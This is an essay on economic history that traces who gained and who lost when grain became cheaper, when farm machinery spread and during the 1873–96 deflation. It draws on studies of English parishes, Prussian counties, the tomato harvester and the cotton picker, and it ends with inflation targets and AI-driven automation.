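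In a hypothetical example, grain falls in price by 30% and makes up 20% of workers' spending, so their usual basket costs 6% less. In a country where a tenth of workers grow grain, wages fall by 3%, leaving workers about 3% better off (0.97 ÷ 0.94 is about 1.03). In a country where a third of workers grow grain, wages fall by 10%, leaving workers about 4% worse off (0.90 ÷ 0.94 is about 0.96), although they pay the same price for grain.

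Landowners lose far more in both countries. If wages and rent each make up half the cost of growing grain, and the price of grain falls 30% while wages fall 3%, rent on grain land has to fall by half or more, assuming the land has no other use.

In *The European Grain Invasion, 1870–1913*, O'Rourke (1997) found that the gap in grain prices narrowed dramatically between America and Britain, but less between America and other European countries, or within Europe. He estimated that cheaper grain lowered land rents throughout Europe, by amounts that varied between countries, and that grain tariffs raised rents. He also estimated that cheaper grain raised real wages in Britain and lowered them elsewhere in Europe.

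These estimates isolate the effect of cheaper grain. A country's real wages could rise over the whole period, because of new industry for example, and still be lower than they would have been if grain had stayed expensive. The effect on wages was positive in Britain and negative elsewhere because a smaller share of British workers farmed. In the formula, the size of the price fall changes only how large the gain or loss is. In Germany, 43% of the workforce was still in agriculture in 1882. Not all of them grew grain, but the share was much higher than in Britain, where most people had already left farming and much of the grain they ate was imported.

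The result for Britain is more certain than the results for other countries. O'Rourke and Williamson mention an earlier simulation of Sweden in which trade with America raised real wages, although the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell had argued that trade would reduce the demand for Swedish workers. The simulation covered the prices of traded goods in general, not only grain, which may account for part of the difference. Still, when the gain from cheaper food and the loss from lower pay are close in size, modest changes in a model can reverse the result.

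Another measure, the ratio of wages to land rents, moved more uniformly across Europe. It had fallen for centuries as populations grew and land became scarcer, then began to rise around 1800 in France, 1850 in England and 1870 in the Netherlands. O'Rourke and Williamson argue that opening up to trade contributed as much to this rise as industrialisation did. The rise means that workers gained relative to landowners, who were usually much richer, but not necessarily that workers could buy more. In the second invented country, for example, wages fall by 10% and rents by half, so the ratio rises sharply while workers get poorer.

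### English wheat land and English grassland

The losses fell unevenly within Britain, which national averages don't show. Heblich and colleagues put together records of population, jobs, property values and poor relief between 1801 and 1901 for over 10,000 parishes, the smallest units of local government in England and Wales. They compare the west of the country, where wetter, cooler and hillier land suits grass for cattle and sheep, with the east, where drier, flatter land with deeper soil suits wheat. In 1852 the agricultural writer James Caird drew a line down the middle of England between the "grazing counties" and the "corn counties", and modern United Nations data on soil and climate match it closely.

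Wheat became cheaper relative to grassland products such as meat, milk, butter and wool. Its average price relative to these products fell by about 15% between 1815–46 and 1846–71, and by a further 26% in 1871–1901, for a total fall of about 37%. Wheat imports grew more than fivefold between 1846 and 1871 and by another 77% by 1901. The New World's share of these imports rose from 17% to 43% in the first period and to 95% in the second.

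Farmers responded by cutting the area under cereals by 29% and expanding permanent pasture by 35% between 1871 and 1901. This was bad for labourers, because keeping sheep takes much less labour than growing wheat. Between 1851 and 1901, the share of workers who were farm labourers fell by more than 20 percentage points in the eastern parishes best suited to wheat, compared with less than 10 points in the western parishes least suited to it.

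To separate the effect of grain from other changes in Victorian England, Heblich and colleagues follow each parish over time and allow for differences between parishes that could have affected their growth. Parishes with good and bad wheat land grew similarly before the repeal of the Corn Laws, but by 1901 the population of parishes well suited to wheat had fallen by 18% relative to the others, and property values by 24%. More people in these parishes also needed poor relief.

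Both figures are relative declines, so a wheat parish could have kept growing, but more slowly than others. The property values come from tax assessments of what land and buildings would rent for in a year, so they include cottages, shops and factories as well as fields. A village that loses a fifth of its people will have empty cottages, which account for some of the 24% decline.

The timing fits the grain invasion, and so does the change in the kinds of jobs people held. Manufacturing's share of jobs changed by about the same amount in the wheat parishes as in the rest. If factories had simply been drawing people off the land, the wheat parishes should have shifted towards manufacturing more quickly. Instead, they shifted more towards services, including domestic work for the gentry.

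Comparing parishes cannot show whether landowners as a group lost, so Heblich and colleagues also built a model of the whole country. In the model, each parish sells at world market prices. Workers can move between parishes but have personal preferences about where to live, while landowners cannot move their land. When they lower the price of arable crops and hold everything else constant, rents fall by about 10% in the places best suited to wheat and rise by about 10% in the places least suited.

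Rents can rise in some places because land has more than one use. A wheat field can become pasture, and because grazing needs more land per worker than wheat does, the switch supports the demand for land while reducing the demand for labourers. This is why the changes are much milder than the collapse in rent in the invented example, where land could only grow grain. People who leave the wheat parishes also push up rents where they settle. A landowner in the rainy west could therefore gain in the same decade that a landowner in the east was ruined. These local gains are compatible with O'Rourke's claim that cheap grain lowered British rents overall.

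### Leaving the land in Prussia

Prussia, the largest state in the German Empire, had many more people working in farming than Britain, so it stood to lose much more from cheap grain. German grain imports from the United States and Argentina grew from almost nothing in the 1880s to more than 400 million marks a year at their peak. *Trade Shocks, Labor Markets and Elections in the First Globalization* (Bräuer, Hungerland and Kersting, 2021) studies how these imports affected Prussian counties between 1880 and 1910.

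To measure each county's exposure, they divided the change in Germany's net imports of each crop among the counties according to how much land each had planted with that crop. They then added up the results for all of a county's crops and divided the total by its number of workers. Wheat-growing counties came out as much more exposed than rye-growing ones, because imports of rye hardly changed.

German imports can also rise for domestic reasons, such as a bad harvest, which would confuse cause and effect. The study therefore used the growth of American and Argentine sales in Italy to isolate the part of the rise that came from the Americas. Like Germany, Italy was a new and quickly industrialising country, but it did not share Germany's harvests.

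In counties with a trade shock one standard deviation larger, employment grew 0.5 percentage points a year more slowly, which adds up to about 7% fewer jobs over fifteen years. But income per head in these counties did not fall, and neither death rates nor voting patterns changed. The later journal version, *Trade Shocks, Labour Markets and Migration in the First Globalisation* (2024), also reports lower total income in the exposed counties but no fall in income per head.

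Migration explains the difference. The migration rate was about four times that of the United States today. Bräuer and Kersting, in *Labour Mobility Mitigating Trade Shocks*, explain that workers went to growing industrial cities, especially those where others from their county had already settled. Most migrants had few skills, but factories hired farmhands with little training. Bräuer and colleagues find some signs that unskilled migrants got jobs in successful industries such as machinery and chemicals. Those who stayed had fewer people to compete with for work, and some farms switched to livestock, which faced less foreign competition.

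The income figures have limitations. Prussia published its income tax statistics for 37 large districts, not for counties. The researchers divided each district's income among its counties according to their urban and rural populations, which assumes that every rural taxpayer in a district earned the same on average. This method would blur the difference if wages fell in one county but not in the next, so they also looked at day labourers' wages, which are available for 1892 and 1901. Average income can also hold steady because the poorest people have left. Income per head also leaves out what people gave up by moving, which for a labourer from the far east of Prussia could include their home and most of the people they knew.

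This result and O'Rourke's finding that cheap grain lowered real wages outside Britain can both be true, because the Prussian study compares counties with each other and so cannot detect a loss that all of them shared. When farmhands from an exposed county move to Berlin, they keep wages up at home and lower them a little in Berlin. If enough people move, wages end up lower everywhere by a similar amount, and comparing counties shows no effect. Migration in that case spreads the loss over millions of workers without eliminating it, which is much better for the people who would otherwise have borne all of it.

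Migration also worked because German industry was expanding quickly and the cities had jobs. Industry's share of the workforce rose by 6 percentage points in the 25 years after 1882, while agriculture's fell by 8. Bräuer and colleagues contrast this with the effect of Chinese imports on American towns after 2000, when displaced workers moved less and the damage lasted longer. One reason is that skills now tie people more closely to one occupation. If a machine or a foreign competitor replaces the same kind of worker in every town at once, moving does not help much.

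### Who paid for tariffs, and who paid for free trade

Britain let in cheap foreign wheat free of duty from 1869, except for fourteen months in 1902–3, when the government restored the old shilling duty to help pay for the Boer War. Britain had abolished the duty in 1869 partly because of a growing sense that it taxed the poorest people. Many continental governments taxed imported grain instead. Germany introduced tariffs from the late 1870s, backed by a lobby of landowners and heavy industry known as the "alliance of rye and iron". German protection was about average for Europe at the time.

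A grain tariff undoes part of the price fall, and with it part of every gain and loss that the price fall causes. The two invented countries show what this means for workers, ignoring whatever the government does with the revenue:

| Policy | Real wage where a tenth of workers grow grain | Real wage where a third of workers grow grain |
|---|---|---|
| Free trade, grain falls 30% | up 3.2% | down 4.3% |
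| Tariff that halves the fall to 15% | up 1.5% | down 2.1% |
| Tariff that cancels the fall | no change | no change |

Landowners want the tariff in both countries. Workers in the first country should oppose it, since it makes their bread more expensive and protects very little of their pay. In the second country, the tariff protects workers too. If O'Rourke is right about wages, Britain was like the first country and much of the continent was like the second. He suggests these differences partly explain why governments chose different policies.

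The table shows the effects after workers have had time to move. Until then, factory workers in either country get cheaper bread with no new competition for work, while farm labourers bear the whole cut in pay. A German factory worker could therefore have had good reason to oppose a tariff that would have protected wages in the long run.

Tariffs are also an expensive way to help farm workers. Suppose a country eats 100 tons of grain, grows 80 and imports 20, and a tariff keeps the price 10 marks a ton above the world price. Buyers pay an extra 1,000 marks. The government collects 200 of this on imports, and domestic growers get the other 800. Some of the growers' share pays for farming poor land that would be better as pasture, and much of the rest ends up as rent. A labourer with no land benefits only through higher wages, and also pays more for bread.

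Under free trade, the people and places that grew wheat bore the loss. In England these were landowners in the east, who couldn't move their land, and labourers, who could leave or ask the parish for help. Poor relief rose in the wheat parishes, but it only kept people from destitution and fell far short of replacing what they had lost. The buyers who gained were spread across the country, and nobody asked them to compensate the parishes that had lost work.

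German tariffs softened the fall in grain prices, but protection against American crops stayed roughly constant while imports soared, and people kept leaving the exposed counties. Bräuer and colleagues find that in national elections the hardest-hit counties did not swing towards the Conservatives or the antisemitic parties any more than other counties did, although historians have often supposed that the farming crisis pushed rural voters towards protectionists and the radical right. Tariffs were already in place by then, and the workers who had lost most had often moved away before they could vote about it, so the result mostly reflects the people who stayed.

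## Farm machines: who gained from cheap food and who was displaced

English farm labourers were losing work to machines long before cheap American wheat arrived. Many relied on threshing (beating harvested grain with a flail to loosen it from its husks) for up to half of their winter income. Andrew Meikle, a Scottish millwright, invented a threshing machine in 1786, and after 1810 it became cheap and reliable enough to spread. Horse-powered machines raised output per worker about fivefold, and water-powered ones about tenfold.

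### The Swing riots

The Swing riots broke out in Kent in August 1830 and spread to 45 counties. They were named after "Captain Swing", an invented leader whose name appeared on threatening letters. More than 3,000 cases of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on officials followed, and rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830. The army put the riots down, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

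Bad weather, a poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium contributed to the unrest. Caprettini and Voth (2020) try to isolate the part that machines played in *Rage against the Machines*. They used farm surveys and newspaper advertisements to locate machines, then matched them to riots in 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1% of the parishes with a machine on record and in 13.6% of the others.

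This comparison could understate the machines' effect, because farmers who feared a riot might not have bought a machine, or overstate it, because places with machines might have been restless for other reasons. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes by soil type. Wheat was the only crop that repaid the cost of machine threshing, and British farmers grew less of it on heavy clay. Parishes entirely on heavy soil had about half as many machines as parishes with no heavy soil, and far fewer riots. Before 1830, soil had made no clear difference to unrest, which supports the view that the machines caused the later gap.

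By this method, each extra machine led to about 6.5 more riots, compared with less than 0.4 in the simple comparison. The larger number is hard to take literally because most machines were missing from the records. Rioters attacked threshers in 320 parishes, but only 36 of these had advertisements for one. If the records included about one machine in nine, each actual machine led to less than one extra riot.

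Machines were less strongly linked to riots where there was other work nearby. In the half of parishes closest to a manufacturing centre, the link was only a third as strong as in the other half. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which labourers used to keep a cow or a few sheep. The soil method does not work well on half the parishes at a time, so these are simple correlations, which Caprettini and Voth call suggestive. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) overstates this in claiming that areas with other work saw "few if any riots".

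Caprettini and Voth also report winter unemployment of 7.6% where machines had spread and 5.5% elsewhere, with no difference in summer. Average winter unemployment in their summary table is 12.8%, so the two lower figures probably measure how far winter unemployment exceeded summer unemployment. Either way, the gap is about two percentage points, and it leaves out labourers who kept their jobs but earned less.

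Cheaper bread could not have made up for much of this. Suppose threshing accounted for a tenth of the cost of wheat, and the machine cut that cost by four-fifths. Wheat would become at most 8% cheaper, so a labourer who lost a tenth of the year's income would be worse off even if the family bought nothing but bread.

### American farming from 1900 to 2000

Farming employed about 41% of American workers in 1900, 16% in 1945, 4% in 1970 and 2% in 2000, according to Quartz's *Every automation wave in history created more jobs than it destroyed*. Tractors came too late to explain the first part of this fall. Engineers built steam engines for ploughing in the 1830s, but as *What steam power and generative AI have in common* explains, the early machines could weigh over 30,000 pounds, broke down easily and cost too much for a small farm. Combines, which cut and thresh grain in one pass, saved less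 while farmers still had to keep horses to pull them.

In 1917 Henry Ford brought out the Fordson, a tractor that weighed a few thousand pounds and cost under $1,000. Annual production rose from about 6,000 in 1918 to 99,000 in 1926, and combines spread across the wheat farms of the Great Plains in the same decade. But early tractors could not drive between rows of growing corn without crushing the plants, and in 1940 most farms still had horses or mules and no tractor. By 1930, though, farming's share of jobs had already fallen to about 20%. Jobs in towns were multiplying, which would have lowered that share even if nobody had left the land.

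Between 1930 and 1960, by contrast, output per hour of farm work quadrupled, farming's share of jobs fell to 6%, and the number of farms dropped from over 6.5 million to just over 3 million. The number of self-employed and family farm workers fell by 73% between 1950 and 2000, from 7.6 million to 2.06 million, while hired farm employment fell by 51%.

Food also fell as a share of family spending, from about 43% in 1901 to 13% in 2002–03, according to household surveys by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. A further price cut therefore became worth less to families. A 10% fall in food prices would have saved the 1901 family about 4.3% of its spending, but the later family only 1.3%. The drop in food's share does not measure how much cheaper food became, because families spend a smaller share on food as they get richer, whatever happens to its price.

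A fall in farm prices saves shoppers even less because most of the cost of many foods now comes after the harvest. Alston and Pardey show that agriculture's share of American GDP fell from 17% in 1917 to 0.81% in 2018. In an example from AI Frontiers, farmers sell corn for about 10 cents a pound, while a one-pound bag of corn chips costs $4. Halving the price of corn would take about five cents off the bag, or just over 1%.

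### Cochrane's treadmill

Cheap food came partly at the expense of farmers' incomes. In 1958 the American economist Willard Cochrane explained how, and called the process a treadmill. The Canadian Agri-Food Policy Institute's *Farmers as Price Takers* (2005) explains that one farm is too small to affect the market price, so each farmer gains from any technology that lowers costs or raises yields. When most farmers adopt it, supply grows faster than demand and the price falls for everybody.

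Imagine 100 family farms that each grow 1,000 bushels of grain a year. A bushel costs 60 cents to grow and sells for $1, which leaves each family $400. A new machine cuts the cost to 40 cents a bushel, including the machine itself, and lets each family grow 1,200 bushels. People don't eat much more when food gets cheaper, so assume the price elasticity of demand is 0.5.

| Farms with the machine | Price of a bushel | Income with the machine | Income without it |
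|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first | $1.00 | $720 | $400 |
| Half | $0.83 | $512 | $226 |
| Nearly all | $0.69 | $353 | $94 |

The first family to buy the machine nearly doubles its income. Once half the families have one, a family without it has lost over 40% of its income, although nothing has changed on its own farm. In the end, even the families with machines earn less than they did before anyone had one, but a family that gave up its machine would earn even less. Crop buyers do very well, paying about $83,000 for 120,000 bushels when they used to pay $100,000 for 100,000.

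The result depends on the low elasticity. If the elasticity were 2, the price would fall only to 91 cents, and families with the machine would end up with about $615. Families without it would still lose, but they would have $313 instead of $94.

Families who can't live on $94 sell or rent out their land. If half the families leave, and the rest can work twice the land at the same cost per bushel, each remaining family earns about $707. Something similar happened in the United States, where the median farm household had an income of $95,418 in 2022, compared with $74,580 for all households. That comparison leaves out the families who had to give up farming.

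Part of the gain went into land prices, especially when the government supported farm prices. Herdt and Cochrane (1966) explain in *Farm Land Prices and Farm Technological Advance* that better technology and price supports together lead farmers to expect higher incomes, so they bid more for land. In the example, if the government buys enough grain to keep the price at $1, each family with the machine earns an extra $320 a year. A buyer who wants a 5% return would pay up to $6,400 for that income, so competition between buyers could add that much to the price of the farm. Whoever owned the land when the machine arrived keeps the gain, while tenants give it up in higher rent and young farmers borrow more to buy the same fields.

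After the Second World War, the United States also supported farmers by limiting how much land they could plant. Offutt and Shoemaker (1990), in *Agricultural Land, Technology And Farm Policy*, find that the benefits of these limits went to landowners through higher land values. But land's share of the value of farm output fell. New technology let farmers grow more on each acre, and the limits gave them another reason to use it.

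### The tomato harvester

Hired workers had no land to sell when machines replaced them. In California, many of the workers who picked canning tomatoes had come from Mexico under the Bracero programme, which supplied American farms with temporary workers until 1964. Machines picked about 0.5% of the state's crop in 1961, 20% in 1965, 70% in 1966 and 99.9% in 1970, according to *Contradictory Impacts*, a history of the harvester by The Henry Ford museum.

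Twelve people rode on each early machine to sort the fruit. Harvesting this way took 2.9 hours of labour per ton, which the farm economics magazine Choices (2012) puts at 60% less than picking by hand. Good hand pickers needed only about 5.3 hours, so the saving over them was closer to 45%. Harvesting costs fell from around $17 a ton to just under $10.

Schmitz and Seckler (1970), in *Mechanized Agriculture and Social Welfare*, estimated the return to society on public and private spending to develop the harvester. It was about 1,000% before subtracting the pickers' losses, or roughly $10 for every dollar of research. They found that compensating the displaced workers for their lost wages would still have left a very high return, but nobody compensated them. The pickers had no union to demand it, and the labour laws of the 1930s had left farm workers without the bargaining rights that factory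 workers had.

Most of the gain went to buyers. Kim, Schaible and colleagues, in *Economic Impacts on Consumers, Growers, and Processors Resulting from Mechanical Tomato Harvesting*, estimated the gains from 1960 to 1977 under four assumptions about what labour would have cost without the machine:

| Group | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers | $297 million | $733 million |
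| Processors (mainly canneries) | $70 million | $197 million |
| Growers | $70 million | $197 million |

Consumers therefore received about two-thirds of the total. A few canneries bought most of the crop and could hold down the price they paid. Earlier work had treated them as competitive buyers and so credited their share of the gain to consumers. The growers' gain is the least certain of the three. An earlier study, which made different assumptions about how growers respond to prices, put it anywhere from a loss of $62 million, which would fit Cochrane's treadmill, to a gain of $164 million.

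Some growers lost out because the machine was expensive and paid for itself only on a large farm. The news organisation FERN reports that 80% of the state's tomato growers soon went out of business. Another count shows a much smaller fall, from 1,072 growers in 1964 to 845 in 1975, while the average grower's tomato crop rose from 132 to 354 acres.

The number of jobs lost is also uncertain. California's tomato acreage more than doubled between 1960 and 1977, which created work in canneries and on the machines. For this reason, Charlton, Taylor and colleagues (2019), in *Innovations for a Shrinking Agricultural Workforce*, consider the overall effect on farm workers unknown. Cannery jobs were little help to pickers who lived too far away or weren't hired. Some of the picking jobs might have disappeared anyway. Field workers were leaving for better-paid jobs in town before the harvester went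 on sale, according to Time's *Agriculture*, and one account holds that without the machine the crop would have moved to Mexico.

The success with tomatoes encouraged forecasts that soon proved wrong. Martin (2024), in *Can U.S. Farm Workers Be Replaced by Machines?*, describes a study for the US Department of Labor whose researchers concluded that farms would need no seasonal workers within a decade. In 1970 they urged the government to train farm workers for other jobs. Nearly half a century later, people still picked almost all fresh fruit and vegetables by hand, because machines bruised the fruit or could not detect which was ripe.

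### Could the winners have paid the losers?

Economists often use the Kaldor–Hicks test, which a change passes if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers in full and still be better off. The winners do not have to pay that compensation. The tomato harvester passed easily on Schmitz and Seckler's figures, but passing the test did not replace the season's wages that a displaced picker lost.

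Whether the winners from a machine could fully compensate the displaced workers depends heavily on what those workers do next. Suppose picking a ton by hand costs $17, all of it wages. With a machine, wages come to $7 and the machine costs $3, so the saving is $7 a ton, while workers lose $10 in wages. If they never find other work, the saving falls $3 short of their loss, a gap equal to the cost of the machine. If new jobs replace $6 of the lost pay, their loss is $4, and the winners could cover it and keep $3. Leaving aside the benefit of extra sales at a lower price, the winners can afford full compensation only if the displaced workers earn back at least as much as the machine costs.

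The compensation would have been harder to collect and distribute than to afford. Consumers gained through small savings on ketchup and canned tomatoes, spread over millions of households, so the money would have had to come from a tax on tomatoes or on the machines, or from the general budget. Somebody would also have had to find the pickers, who moved between farms and crops and often went home to Mexico. Charlton and colleagues note that in most cases nobody identified the people who lost out.

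In 1979 activists sued the University of California for using public money to develop a machine that put people out of work and helped mainly large growers. They lost, though FERN credits the case with leading to public funding for local food programmes. That money went to other people, years after the pickers had lost their jobs.

### The cotton picker and the people who had already left

In the American South, many landowners grew cotton with sharecroppers, families who worked a plot for a share of the crop. An inventor patented a cotton-picking machine in 1850, but nobody produced one commercially for almost a century. The Rust picker, patented in 1933, could do the work of 50 to 100 people. It cut the labour needed for cotton by only about 75%, probably because other jobs such as weeding still needed many workers. Steel shortages delayed large-scale production until after the Second World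 War.

The mechanical cotton picker could not have started the Great Migration, in which millions of black Southerners moved to cities in the North and West between about 1910 and 1970. The historian Donald Holley argues that most of them left for better-paid industrial jobs. Landowners were often slow to buy the picker, which was expensive and unfamiliar.

Wages can help show whether machines push farm workers out or cities draw them away. If machines push them out, more workers compete for the remaining hand-picking, and its pay falls. If workers leave for the cities first, pickers become scarce and their pay rises, which gives landowners a reason to buy machines to replace the people who have already gone.

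The cotton picker probably displaced some Southern farm families, while others had left before it came into use. A family that moved from Mississippi to Chicago in 1920 left too early to be displaced by it, but one still sharecropping in 1955 might well have lost its living to the machine. By then some of the old cotton land was being planted with rice and soybeans, which machines could plant and harvest, so there was less other farm work nearby. The causes are harder to separate in the years between, because in the 1930s the federal government paid landowners to plant less cotton, and some landowners evicted sharecroppers before they had any machine to replace them.

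Mechanising one crop could also make workers scarce in another. California's grape growers had relied on people who stayed on after the grape harvest to pick cotton. Once machines picked the cotton, these workers left the area earlier, and the grape growers ran short of labour.

### Why cheap feed did not save the horse

*No Hands Touch the Land*, published in the magazine Science for the People, quotes Flavio Martinez, a California farmworker, as saying that once growers had tractors, "they cut the horses' necks and ate horsemeat". Martinez thought this might be kinder than what the growers had planned for the workers. American farms had over 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and fewer than 3 million in 1960.

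Farmers replaced horses with tractors even though feed became cheaper. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, as tractors spread and fewer horses needed feeding. Horses aren't paid wages, but a farmer keeps one only while its work is worth more than its upkeep. Suppose upkeep costs $100 a year, half of it for feed, and the horse's work is worth $120. If the price of feed halves, upkeep falls only to $75, because stables, vets and the farmer's own time don't get cheaper. If tractors also reduce the value of the horse's work to $60, the farmer gets rid of it.

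Being relatively good at one job did not make a horse worth keeping either. Suppose a horse can plough one acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), while a tractor can plough five acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The horse is worse at both but comes closer to the tractor at ploughing. If the horse ploughs an acre, the tractor has time to haul another 10 ton-miles. But if those 10 ton-miles earn less than the horse costs to keep, the farmer is better off without the horse.

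Until about 1900, new machines often created more work for horses. Railways put long-distance coaches out of business, but passengers and goods still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Then motor vehicles and tractors took over nearly everything that horses did, including the short trips. Farm workers could move to factories, offices and shops, which had many jobs that a tractor couldn't do. The main doubt about using farm history to predict AI's effects is whether AI will leave people as many alternatives.

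Farmers also controlled the number of horses, and when horses lost their value, farmers bred fewer and the population shrank. Martinez's description was too grim for most horses, since slaughterhouses took relatively few before the late 1940s. People decide for themselves whether to have children, and existing workers do not disappear when wages fall. But this means the supply of labour may take decades to shrink, which is too slow to do much to push wages back up.

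Horses owned nothing, so the savings from cheap feed and the profits from tractors went to the farmer. Workers can own land, houses or shares in the companies that make the machines, and the income from this property can continue after their wages stop. A farm family that sold its fields at least left with some money, but most Swing rioters, sharecroppers and tomato pickers had little or no property.

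Workers can also use votes to claim part of the gain, as American farmers did when they won price supports. The Swing rioters could not vote. AI Frontiers argues that their riots added to the pressure for the Reform Act of 1832, but the Act gave the vote to the middle class and not to farm labourers. Southern states kept most black sharecroppers from voting until the 1960s, and the Mexican workers who picked California's tomatoes under the Bracero programme could not vote in the United States.

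## When all prices fall: debts and wages from 1873 to today's inflation targets

Many goods besides wheat got cheaper between 1873 and 1896, and the general price level fell in Britain, the United States and most of the countries they traded with. If wages fall by the same percentage as prices, a day's pay buys as much as before, unlike when wheat alone gets cheaper. But the amount of money owed on a debt stays the same, and so do any wages that employers cannot cut. Deflation can therefore make some people richer and others poorer even when relative prices do not change.

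### Gold and falling prices, 1873–96

American consumer prices fell by about 30% between 1873 and 1896, or a little over 1.5% a year, and British retail prices fell by roughly a quarter. Wholesale prices, which cover raw materials such as cotton, iron and grain, fell further in both countries. Money wages dropped in the slump of the 1870s, then recovered, and by 1896 were close to their 1873 level. Real wages therefore rose, by perhaps two-fifths in Britain and by between a quarter and two-fifths in the United States. All these figures are rough because the records are patchy.

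Output grew too, roughly doubling in the United States and rising by about half in Britain. The growth was uneven, especially in America, where financial panics in 1873 and 1893 each led to years of high unemployment.

Prices fell partly because of the gold standard, under which a government promised to exchange its currency for a fixed weight of gold. This tied the amount of money in a country to its stock of gold. Germany switched to gold in the early 1870s and the United States returned to it in 1879, so demand for gold rose while mines produced little more of it. Meanwhile, railways, steamships and machinery were increasing the supply of goods. If total spending grows by 1% a year and output by 3%, the average price has to fall by about 2% a year. Prices began to rise again after 1896, when new mines, above all in South Africa, greatly increased the supply of gold.

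### What deflation did to a farm mortgage

A hypothetical farm grows 1,000 bushels of wheat a year, sells them for $1 each and spends $600 on supplies and wages. The farmer has a $1,000 mortgage at 8% interest. Then all prices and wages fall by 20%. For each new sum, the last column shows the amount that would have bought the same goods at the old prices.

| | Before | After | After, at the old prices |
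|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat sales | $1,000 | $800 | $1,000 |
| Supplies and wages | $600 | $480 | $600 |
| Interest | $80 | $80 | $100 |
| Left for the farmer | $320 | $240 | $300 |

The farm produces as much as before, but goods worth $20 a year now go to the lender instead of the farmer. Paying off the mortgage takes 1,250 bushels instead of 1,000. If a new machine also raised the harvest by a quarter, the farmer could still pay off the mortgage with one year's crop, but with the same harvest as before it would take a crop and a quarter.

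None of this has to happen if borrower and lender both expect the deflation. If they expect prices to fall by 2% a year, a loan that would carry 8% interest with stable prices should carry about 6%. But the deflation was largely unexpected, according to *Good versus Bad Deflation* (2004), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. Many farm mortgages lasted only about five years, which limited the damage. Prices falling by 2% a year add about 11% to the real burden of a loan in that time, and the farmer can then try to borrow again at a lower rate.

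American farmers were right that their debts had become harder to pay. They also complained that the prices of their crops had fallen faster than those of the manufactured goods they bought, but the evidence for this is weaker. In Sharp's estimates, the price of wheat on American farms fell only slightly more than wholesale prices in general. Those wholesale prices include farm products, though, so a comparison with manufactured goods alone might show a larger gap.

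Many farmers wanted the government to coin silver as well as gold, which would have put more money into circulation and raised prices. William Jennings Bryan ran for president on this promise in 1896 and lost, doing badly in the industrial states. Factory workers had less reason than farmers to want higher prices. A worker with few debts and a steady wage gained from deflation and would have lost from inflation until wages caught up.

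### Good deflation and bad deflation

Deflation can also put people out of work. When prices fall and pay stays the same, the product wage (pay relative to the price of what workers produce) rises. Unless output per hour rises as much, employers have to cut pay or lay people off.

Economists distinguish deflation caused by rising supply from deflation caused by falling demand. In Bordo and Redish's *Is Deflation depressing?* (2003), deflation is good when supply grows faster than demand, perhaps because of new technology. It is bad when demand falls faster than any growth in supply, as in the Great Depression of 1929–33. Bordo and Redish studied the United States and Canada from 1870 to 1913 and concluded that this distinction was too simple for the years before 1896, when prices fell both because supply was growing and because money was scarce. Money also affected output more in Canada than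 in the United States.

Bordo, Landon Lane and Redish (2004), in *Good versus Bad Deflation*, tried to measure the two causes in the United States, Britain and Germany. In theory, an improvement in supply lowers prices and raises output, while a shortage of money lowers both, at least for a while. They attributed movements in prices and output to these kinds of shock. They found that both had pushed prices down, but the shortage of money had done little harm to output, so they judged the deflation "primarily good". They suggested that the short-run supply curve was very steep, so when demand fell, sellers cut prices much more than production. Sellers did not respond this way in the 1930s.

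This does not settle the matter for the United States, where *Deflation, Productivity Shocks and Gold*, which covers 1880 to 1914, finds both good and bad deflation. A test based on total output also cannot detect the farmers' main complaint. In the mortgage example, the farm grows as much wheat after prices fall as before, and the lender gains exactly what the farmer loses.

Borio, Erdem and colleagues (2015) studied a much larger sample in *The costs of deflations*, covering 140 years and up to 38 economies. They found only a weak link between deflation and slower growth, and it came mostly from the Great Depression. Falls in asset prices, especially property prices after the Second World War, were more strongly linked to slower growth.

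*The costs of deflations* also found no evidence that high debt had made falling consumer prices more harmful to the economy. The most damaging combination it found was falling property prices with high private debt. That may be because house prices can fall much further and faster than consumer prices, and their fall wipes out the security for the loan. These findings are averages over very different episodes. They suggest that cheaper goods need not cause a slump, but they cannot rule out a bad deflation in a particular country.

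### How an inflation target changes the form of the gain

Most central banks now aim for low, steady inflation rather than letting the general price level drift down as it did under the gold standard. The US Federal Reserve aims for 2% a year, which its chair called "a firm, fixed target" in an August speech (Warsh (2026), in *In Our Time*). If automation makes some goods cheaper and pulls average inflation below 2%, the central bank can lower interest rates. Households and firms then borrow and spend more, and other prices and wages rise.

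Suppose automated goods make up a quarter of spending, and their price falls by 10% relative to everything else. Workers keep the same share of the gain in both columns:

| Yearly change | Other prices stay level | Central bank achieves 2% inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Price of automated goods | −10% | −5.5% |
| Other prices | 0% | +4.5% |
| Average price | −2.5% | +2% |
| Nominal wage | 0% | +4.5% |
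| Real wage | +2.5% | +2.5% |

Workers are equally well off in both cases. In the first they notice lower prices, while in the second they notice a pay rise and complain about the cost of everything else. Anyone who looks only at prices would underestimate the gain in the second case. Borrowers do better with the target, because a fixed debt takes about 4% fewer hours of work to repay. If lenders had expected this, they would have charged more interest.

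The central bank influences only the average. It cannot decide which prices rise or ensure that wages rise with them. A translator whose work AI has taken over may face the 4.5% increase in rent and food without an increase in pay.

### Why early automation could raise prices

Fornaro and Wolf (2026) argue in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* that automation can raise inflation at first, although many people expect it to lower inflation by making production cheaper. In their model, workers spend everything they earn, and owners of capital save more as they get richer. Making goods takes many tasks, and AI increases the share that machines can do.

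In the model, the labour share equals the share of tasks that people still do, so it falls as soon as firms automate more. Output rises too, but it takes time to build the machines. If everybody is to stay in work during this period, the real wage has to fall. With invented numbers:

1. Wages start at 60% of income, and automation cuts this to 54%.
2. At first, output rises by only 4%. With the same number of people in work, the real wage falls by about 6% (0.54 × 1.04 ÷ 0.60 is about 0.94).
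3. If nominal wages don't fall, prices have to rise by nearly 7% to bring the real wage down that far.
4. Once firms have built enough machines to raise output by 20%, the real wage is 8% above its starting level.

Employers rarely cut nominal wages. Contracts often fix pay for a year or more, and people tend to resent a pay cut more than a price rise that costs them just as much. In the model, nominal wages stay level at full employment and fall only when there is unemployment. A central bank therefore has to choose between higher inflation for a while and fewer jobs. Nineteenth-century sliding-scale contracts avoided this problem by cutting pay automatically when prices fell.

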